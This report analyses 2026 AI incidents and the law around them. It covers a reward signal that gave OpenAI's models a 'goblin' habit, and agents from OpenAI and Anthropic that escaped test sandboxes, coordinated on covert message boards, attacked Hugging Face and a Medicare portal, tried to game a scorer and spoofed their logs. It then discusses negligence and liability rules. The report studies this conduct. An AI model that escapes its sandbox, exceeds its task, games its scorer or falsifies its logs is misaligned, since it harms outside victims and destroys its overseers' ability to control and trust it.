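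The habit probably began before GPT-5.1, a possibility OpenAI acknowledges. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a language blog, dates the first "gremlin" in its writer's chats to November 23, 2024, under GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 27, 2025. The writer had assumed that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to sound like Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they show that ChatGPT was already using them.

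### From a personality to a reward signal

Creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the answers gives

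$$\text{Nerdy: } \frac{66.7}{2.5}\approx 27 \qquad \text{everything else: } \frac{33.3}{97.5}\approx 0.34$$

Nerdy's share of goblin mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of answers, and it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT did.

OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration under Nerdy alone can't show whether the prompt, the training or the users caused it. A request for playful language invites odd metaphors, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. The change over time is better evidence. Mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by PC Gamer. Unless the prompt or its users changed a great deal between the two models, neither can explain a fortyfold rise.

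OpenAI suspected that the habit came from training its models to follow personality instructions. It had Codex compare the scores of training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

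A signal with no bias toward creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, in which case 16 favoured creatures. A fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be chance unless the datasets overlap heavily. The percentage shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

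It also doesn't show that the word itself earned the higher score. An answer with a goblin may be more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded those. Someone could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "little fault" in an answer and scoring both versions with the signal. Training would have produced more goblins in either case, but the fix would differ. If the signal favoured playfulness in general, deleting creature words would not remove the reward for it, and Bogdanovici predicts that another stylistic marker would replace them.

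### How the habit spread

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the prompt, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion in each case. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would have risen tenfold, although nearly all the mentions would still be in the Nerdy answers.

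The released models showed a less even pattern. In the same chart, mentions rose by 737% under a personality called Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures and the training figures can both be true, because the chart compares two finished models used by different people under different prompts. The chart suggests that in the product the habit spread mainly where the tone was already playful.

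OpenAI thinks later training may have spread the habit further. The Nerdy reward made creature metaphors more frequent in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as examples for supervised training, where a model learns to imitate good answers. The model then mentioned goblins more often.

How far such a loop goes depends on how much material the developer reuses. Say that $b$ is the rate of goblins in examples written by people, $s$ is the share of examples that come from an earlier model, and each round of rewards multiplies the rate by $r$. If $g_k$ is the rate after round $k$, then

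$$g_{k+1}=r\left[(1-s)\,b+s\,g_k\right]$$

With $r=2$ and no reuse, every model ends up at $2b$. If a quarter of the examples are reused, the rate rises toward $3b$ and levels off. If three quarters are reused, it goes from $2b$ to $3.5b$ to $5.75b$ and keeps climbing, because $r\times s$ is greater than 1. Real training is much messier, but the sketch shows why a small preference can matter more after several models than after one. OpenAI found "many" examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data but didn't say what share they made up, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closest.

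The loop would also explain why the habit persisted after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Mentions fell, but GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, showed a further increase over GPT-5.4. So the company removed the reward signal from future training and filtered creature words out of the data. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

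### What outsiders could check

This explanation comes from OpenAI, and apparently nobody outside the company has examined the reward data. There is some independent evidence that the models did use words like "goblin" more over time. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI explained the cause, quotes LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as saying that it saw this increase among GPT models in its own traffic. LM Arena ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction against mentioning creatures.

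The post's own tests mostly failed to elicit mentions of goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against a training artifact, but after OpenAI's announcement added a line conceding that the writer Scott Alexander had been right. Alexander had guessed, nearly correctly, that a few human raters loved goblins and that training had exaggerated their taste. Ten answers were too few to rule out an occasional habit, and asking a model to name an animal is a poor test of the metaphors it uses in a long, joking conversation.

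An experiment published in October 2026 suggests that the habit spreads less automatically than OpenAI's post implies. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models under 15 system prompts to show one of four habits, one of which was using the word "goblin". They then measured how much more often the habit appeared under its training prompt than under the others. A habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. One model used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 points. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, apparently modelled on Nerdy, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

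If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt shouldn't have spread them so evenly. Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When they first taught a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt, the gap after later goblin training under other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. GPT-4o's gremlins suggest that OpenAI's models already had a mild version of the habit in ordinary chat, which may have helped the effects of the Nerdy training spread. This is speculative because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit heavily, used example answers instead of rewards, and worked with models far smaller than GPT-5.

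A reward can only strengthen something the model sometimes writes. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how a model picks up traits from a judge's scores, describes such a leak in a test that banned the names of the animals involved. Words implying a slug still got through. This required, among other things, that the model already wrote such words often (in 17.1% of its candidate answers) and that the judge's preference was tied to them. Goblins seem to have met both conditions.

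### When a surprise becomes a decision

Until November 2025, OpenAI could fairly say that the goblins were a surprise. But it knew that new reward signals could have unintended effects, since one had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic that April. It might have found the habit by listing the words that were unusually common in high-scoring answers for each new reward meant to shape a model's style. This check can find habits that nobody anticipated.

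OpenAI knew about the habit from November until the spring but chose to leave it alone. That was defensible, because a stray goblin in a metaphor does no harm and the company had more serious faults to work on. As a result, though, GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause. The search might not have taken long, because the faulty signal stood out quickly once OpenAI looked.

Staff recognised the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added the instruction against creatures and released the model. Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called this a "band aid solution", which is right about GPT-5.5, though the changes to training should help later models. The habit had begun as a learned property that OpenAI discovered late, but it was now a behaviour the company permitted, because OpenAI knew about it when it shipped the model and tried to suppress it in only one product.

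OpenAI accurately calls the goblin habit a "quirk", although it came from the company's own choice of reward and perhaps from its reuse of the resulting answers. A behaviour can still be a quirk long after its developer has found the cause, so calling it one does not excuse releasing another model that has it.

### If the habit had been dangerous

If the reward had instead favoured slightly excessive doses of a common painkiller in health answers, with the same percentages, OpenAI would have owed its users a search for the cause in November. The absolute rate would have mattered more than the rise, because one bad answer in 10,000 is still a hundred in every million. OpenAI should then have warned users and held back GPT-5.5 until further training had removed the fault and tests in several products had confirmed it. An instruction in Codex would not have been enough, because it did nothing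 for people who used the model elsewhere and OpenAI published a command for deleting it.

*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people were wrong to treat the episode as a cute anecdote. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts every available resource into them. On this view, the goblins are the cleanest evidence so far that optimisation can find an unintended way to satisfy a goal, as it does in Bostrom's story. They are good evidence that this can happen without anyone noticing at first, but weaker evidence about dangerous traits. Mentioning a goblin loses a model few points on any other reward signal, while giving a wrong drug dose should lose points for accuracy and fail a safety test.

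That protection depends on the other signals and tests, and the ones OpenAI had in April 2025 did not stop GPT-4o's flattery. The goblin habit was also unusually easy to find because staff could count a single word across millions of answers, though they still had to work out which mentions of frogs were relevant. Searching for a word would not find wrong doses, so someone would have to check the medical content of each answer.

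## AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and some of the victims had not noticed the break-ins.

| When | Whose agents | What they entered | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July, disclosed July 30 | Anthropic's | Systems of three organisations | A misunderstanding with a testing contractor, which left the test connected to the internet |
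| June 19 Australian time, reported to the government September 10 | OpenAI's | A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | The agent's conduct, which OpenAI called unintentional |
| July 11–13, disclosed by OpenAI July 21 | OpenAI's | Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets | The agents' conduct and weak safeguards |

Meta and Google also had incidents. In August, Meta blamed its incident on its testing partner, Irregular, and in September Google confirmed one involving its Gemini models.

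### What the OpenAI agents were after

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full capabilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around these limits, reached the internet and left messages for one another on a shared internal service. They then took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

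OpenAI first said that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which Fortune (2026) took to mean that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to noze, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the scorer worked.

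According to OpenAI, some agents had read public material about ExploitGym and decided that a correct answer would count only if they reached it in the intended way. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. This gained them no points, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they reached the answer.

Keeping the answers off the internet probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents were mostly working on the scorer. It might have if they had only been looking for answers. Telling them exactly how OpenAI scored the test might have removed this motive, though agents that reason about their scorer could misunderstand something else.

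The finding about motive depends on the agents' written reasoning and logs, which are imperfect evidence. Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excluded the training runs of May and June. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

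During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often, a habit OpenAI believes grew out of other training in which it had let agents cooperate. The agents therefore learned their conduct from training that OpenAI controlled.

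The choice of tasks mattered as well. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, because agents also spend longer on hard problems and so have more time to find the board. But an agent with no acceptable way to give up will eventually run out of legitimate things to try, and OpenAI had given its agents more than a fifth of their tasks without knowing whether any model could do them.

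### Two causes, both necessary

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That sounds like a way of avoiding a choice, but it is probably right. Two parts of the system pass the causal test here. A sandbox without flaws would have kept the agents in, and agents that stuck to their task would have stayed in a flawed one. One can write the chance of an intrusion as

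$$P(\text{boundary fails})\times P(\text{model goes through}\mid \text{boundary fails})$$

and if either factor is zero, no intrusion happens. A company that blames only the boundary is leaving out the second factor, and a company that blames only the model is leaving out the first.

Anthropic's figures show why the second factor is hard to measure. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that a model got into an outside organisation's systems without permission in six of them, four times into the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate that matters counts only the runs that really had an open connection and something to attack. If there were only 600 of those, Claude broke in during 1% of them.

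The models' conduct also differed from case to case. Anthropic had asked Claude to complete "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which players break into a practice target. A model told to attack something might mistake a real company's computer within reach for part of the exercise. This would still be a fault, since an agent with such abilities ought to check, but a smaller one than knowingly going beyond the task. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised the limits of their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that its goal was still to find a solution.

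In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal. This is the clearest example of a model acting beyond its task. The portal's weakness was also a cause, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the Australian government told departments to urgently review their outdated systems. But the government had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's training, so OpenAI can't pass much of the responsibility to whoever maintained the portal.

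The missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face describes a test OpenAI built afterwards to measure how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI cites this as evidence that its public products are much safer than the test was, and it is good evidence if outside researchers can confirm the result.

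A hundredfold fall may not be enough when many agents run at once, though. Suppose one agent in ten attacks the infrastructure under test conditions, and one in a thousand with the safeguards on. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one does it is still

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

and in July one agent's discovery quickly reached hundreds of others.

### Blaming the contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said its models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment. Anthropic identified the third party as Irregular in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding between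 the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's explanation that it and its contractor, Irregular, misunderstood each other is believable, and more candid than blaming Irregular alone. But this is only Anthropic's side of the story. Meta also named Irregular, which suggests a fault in how the contractor worked, but fits equally well with both customers failing to check the same thing.

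The failure was in Irregular's environment, but Anthropic chose the contractor, supplied the models and had them tested without the safeguards that customers get. Checking whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet takes a few minutes, and either company could have required this before the test began. Calling the environment "misconfigured" therefore gives a cause without settling who is responsible, much as "unauthorized modification" did for Grok's prompt. People often set up computers wrongly, so a developer about to test a model's ability to break into systems should assume that the sandbox contains a mistake and look for it.

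The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic reviewed its runs only after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, and it published the results nine days later. Since the records already existed and the review was quick, Anthropic could have done it in the spring. It does deserve credit for looking when nobody had accused it of anything. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have found out.

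### What OpenAI had seen by July

OpenAI had much more warning than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and the technical report gives their dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the board was or why it mattered |
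| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Evidence that agents had gained administrator control of that service | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7 |

On July 8 the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI's next recorded alert came on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

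The late-May sighting resembles the GPT-4o case, in which staff discussed the flattery but the people deciding on the launch may not have heard about it. The June alert is harder to excuse, because the responders correctly identified what was happening. The on-call staff did have some excuse, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so an alert about them might seem like noise, and there was no sign yet of harm to anyone outside. By July 5 that excuse no longer held, because agents had taken control of a service outside their sandboxes. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, after closing the routes it knew about. It could have waited, or run the tests without the shared service, which it removed from that research environment after July 20.

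OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. But all three had already occurred together in its training runs in May. On May 8 an agent with a task it could not complete tried to get outside its sandbox. Four days later another stuck agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and by May 13 more agents had found such notes. The July incident was larger and damaged an outside company. OpenAI says it knows of no earlier case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The group attack was therefore a surprise, but it was foreseeable that agents might break out of a sandbox, because the sandbox was made of software and ExploitGym exists because OpenAI thought its models might be able to break into software.

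Before Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused internal use of a long-running model after other incidents. The pause counts partly in the company's favour, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to stop using a model that caused trouble. It also means OpenAI knew that agents left to work for a long time could overstep their limits, and that stopping them was a practical remedy. The pause was only a general warning about ExploitGym, and the June alert was far more specific. Together they make the decision to let the June run continue look worse, because OpenAI had already stopped one model for misbehaving and had been alerted to another.

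One of OpenAI's agents broke into the government's Medicare portal on June 19, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This might have been the most important warning, but nobody noticed it at the time. OpenAI discovered the break-in on August 11 while reviewing old training runs. It would have known in June if it had been monitoring the runs as they happened.

OpenAI had tested its models extensively, but it had not tested the sandbox well enough, and the failure happened during a test. It has since used its models to search for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and it plans regular automated checks. Since its models were so good at finding flaws, OpenAI could have used them to check the sandbox before the test.

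The intrusions began as learned behaviour that OpenAI discovered late. After June 27 OpenAI also permitted part of it: the message board and the misuse of the shared service. There is no evidence, however, that anyone there knew the agents would attack an outside company. The technical report acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) goes further and finds significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance.

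### Stopping the models and telling the victims

Within a day of the July 19 alert, OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym runs, linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It disclosed its part publicly the next day, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model. Anthropic also paused training for a time, tightened its security and reorganised its staff, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). These pauses came after the harm, but they addressed its cause.

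Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded internally by August 12, Australian time. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, the kind outside researchers use to report website flaws. OpenAI should have phoned someone senior, because its own agent had already used the flaw to get in.

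According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach. It's unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. His silence is difficult to defend if he did. Otherwise, he still hadn't heard about a break-in at a government website weeks after it happened.

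The Australian government caused some of the delay. Services Australia didn't open the email until the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But 83 days had already passed between the intrusion and the email, and OpenAI had known about the intrusion for 30 of them. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, and the data seems to have been aggregate statistics and internal files. That lowers the harm, but the victim should have had the chance to check that finding.

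On October 6 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response was not good enough and that the breach should not have happened. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, having such a procedure earlier would have avoided most of the 30 days in the Medicare case.

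OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A developer has good reason to tell a victim that has already spotted the intruder, because the victim will be asking questions. Discretion works worst when nobody outside has noticed, because the developer can then easily keep quiet and the victim most needs to be told.

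### Australia's review

The Australian government announced the outcome of a rapid review on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations but kept the findings private, so there is no official public account of what caused the agent to break in. In their statement, the ministers called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor in terms of personal privacy.

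The review asks the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty yet, and the government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. The review also asks officials to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

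OpenAI faces no criminal penalty for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In this case, nobody asked a court whether existing law could apply to a company whose agent acted on its own.

The obligations the government is considering include a duty to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development as well as after its release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into all these systems during training or testing, so a rule limited to released products would not have covered any of the break-ins.

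## How the law treats the claim that "the AI did it"

Burke wanted to stop developers from pleading that they hadn't known what their AI would do. He was talking about criminal law, but a person harmed by a chatbot would normally sue for compensation in a civil claim. Ignorance can be a good defence to a civil claim or make almost no difference, depending mainly on whether the claimant has to prove that the company was careless.

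### Negligence and the Hand formula

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defines a breach as conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. A developer's surprise therefore matters, because failing to prevent harm that no careful person would have expected is not a breach.

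Judges also need a way to decide which precautions were reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula. A person owes others a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so in practice $P$ should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

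Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is about to update its chatbot. Checking the update for a particular fault would delay the launch and cost $1 million. A faulty update would do $10 million of harm, and the check catches four faulty updates in five. If 5% of updates have the fault, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $400,000. That is less than the check costs, so the company can reasonably skip it. Now suppose that testers complain about this particular update, and their complaint raises the chance of a fault to 15%. With that warning, the check prevents an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is more than it costs, so the company owes it to its users.

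Courts seldom have figures like these, and juries usually ask what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still useful because it shows where a company can go wrong. A company knows the cost of a delay precisely but has only a vague idea of the harm to strangers, so it will tend to underestimate $P \times L$. A company that never looked for the fault also can't set $P$ at zero, because the relevant estimate is the one a competent developer would have made at the time.

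A developer also can't rely on what everyone else does. Rane points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. If every AI company skipped a cheap test for flattery, they could all be negligent.

### Foreseeing the kind of accident

Rane also describes *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour told him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. In court he argued that he hadn't been intelligent enough to understand the danger, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person and ordered him to pay. A company that releases a chatbot without understanding language models is in much the same position.

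The flaming rat did not excuse the company, because an explosion was one of the dangers that made using gasoline careless. If the rat had bitten the young man instead, using gasoline would not have made the company liable, because it did not increase the risk of a bite.

This limits claims against AI companies too. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test for flattery, and the same update deletes users' files. The skipped test would not by itself make the developer liable for the lost files. A claimant would have to show some other carelessness that made their loss likely.

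### Dividing the fault

Foreseeability is harder to apply when several people or companies contributed to the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that developers can foresee AI failures as a general class, and that this helps show they owe some duty of care. But Yao argues that foreseeability can't determine how to divide the fault.

Yao uses an example from the *New York Times* in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman, the agent's developer and whoever supplied its tools could all have foreseen that an agent might overstep, so a test based only on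 foreseeability would find them equally at fault.

Yao proposes that courts read the agent's log to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. They would ask whether a person had set the goal, whether the agent's steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a serious line without asking. Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the payment. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for the methods the contractor chooses. Liability would therefore move toward the companies that let the agent commit to a payment without confirmation, unless Heyneman had knowingly authorised it to spend.

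Yao acknowledges that the proposal is untested against real judgments. It also depends on logs, which the developer usually holds, so Yao argues that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled them. That is a good rule for a company that keeps poor records, but logs can mislead even when the company is honest. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents spoofed some of their transcripts.

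Yao's criticism is right about the claim that AI is erratic, which applies to everyone involved. It is weaker when people describe the risk narrowly enough to suggest a precaution, because they can then ask who could have taken it. The agent's maker, for example, could have required confirmation before any large payment. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular could each have checked whether the test machines were online, so both would share the fault.

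### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

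In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, treated the chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

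According to the tribunal's decision, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case wrongly attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to Air Canada. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), another analysis of the California bill, repeats a press report that makes this mistake.

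The reason for the chatbot's wrong answer made no difference to Moffatt's case. The tribunal never asked about it, and Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked. Rane says a language model fabricated the answer, but the decision doesn't establish that. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have been repeating an employee's badly written answer.

Air Canada never properly argued that the chatbot's mistake came as a surprise, so the tribunal did not reject that defence. The airline could have described how it had tested the chatbot and how rarely the chatbot made mistakes, and argued that this was reasonable care. The tribunal might still have ruled against the airline, but it would have had to consider whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The decision is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Air Canada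 sent an employee instead of a lawyer to argue the case.

### California's AB 316

California has ruled out the argument that people attribute to Air Canada. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

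TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would stop defendants from arguing about foreseeability and would risk imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. The Assembly committee replied that the bill removed only a "theoretical defense" and did not change the basis for liability. But TechNet's worry had some basis, because the committee's own analysis quoted colleagues who said that defendants might claim their AI had acted unforeseeably, and that the bill was meant to prevent this.

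Legislators then narrowed the bill with amendments in September 2025, which state explicitly that a defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) had already pointed out that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case.

As a result, a company can no longer defend itself by saying "the model did this, not us". It can still argue that no competent developer would have expected the model to do this, which may be enough in a negligence case. This second defense accepts that the company is answerable for the model but denies that it was careless. Lawyers will presumably try to present the first defense as the second, and judges will have to tell them apart.

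A company can also still blame other people. xAI could argue that trolls were at fault for goading Grok into praising Hitler, and an AI company could likewise blame a contractor. The rule therefore changes little for chatbots, and the Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument it bars. The rule may matter more for agents, which can take many steps that nobody specifically asked for. The Assembly committee expected cases in which no one could trace an AI's actions to a human design choice.

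### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The rules cover products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for EU countries to write the rules into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026.

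A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product, including cloud software and AI systems. When judging whether an AI product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A developer who says the model picked up the behaviour by itself is therefore describing one of the factors the court has to weigh against the product.

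The rules on updates matter most for the cases in this report. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that a company can't use this defence when the defect comes from software under its control, an update, or the lack of a needed safety update. If a chatbot is safe at launch and an update later makes it encourage people to stop taking their medication, its developer can't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. According to Mondaq, an update that substantially changes an older product may also bring it under the new rules.

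Under one defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The previous directive had a similar defence, and in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular company knew or what its industry usually did. The relevant period lasts for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it runs the chatbot.

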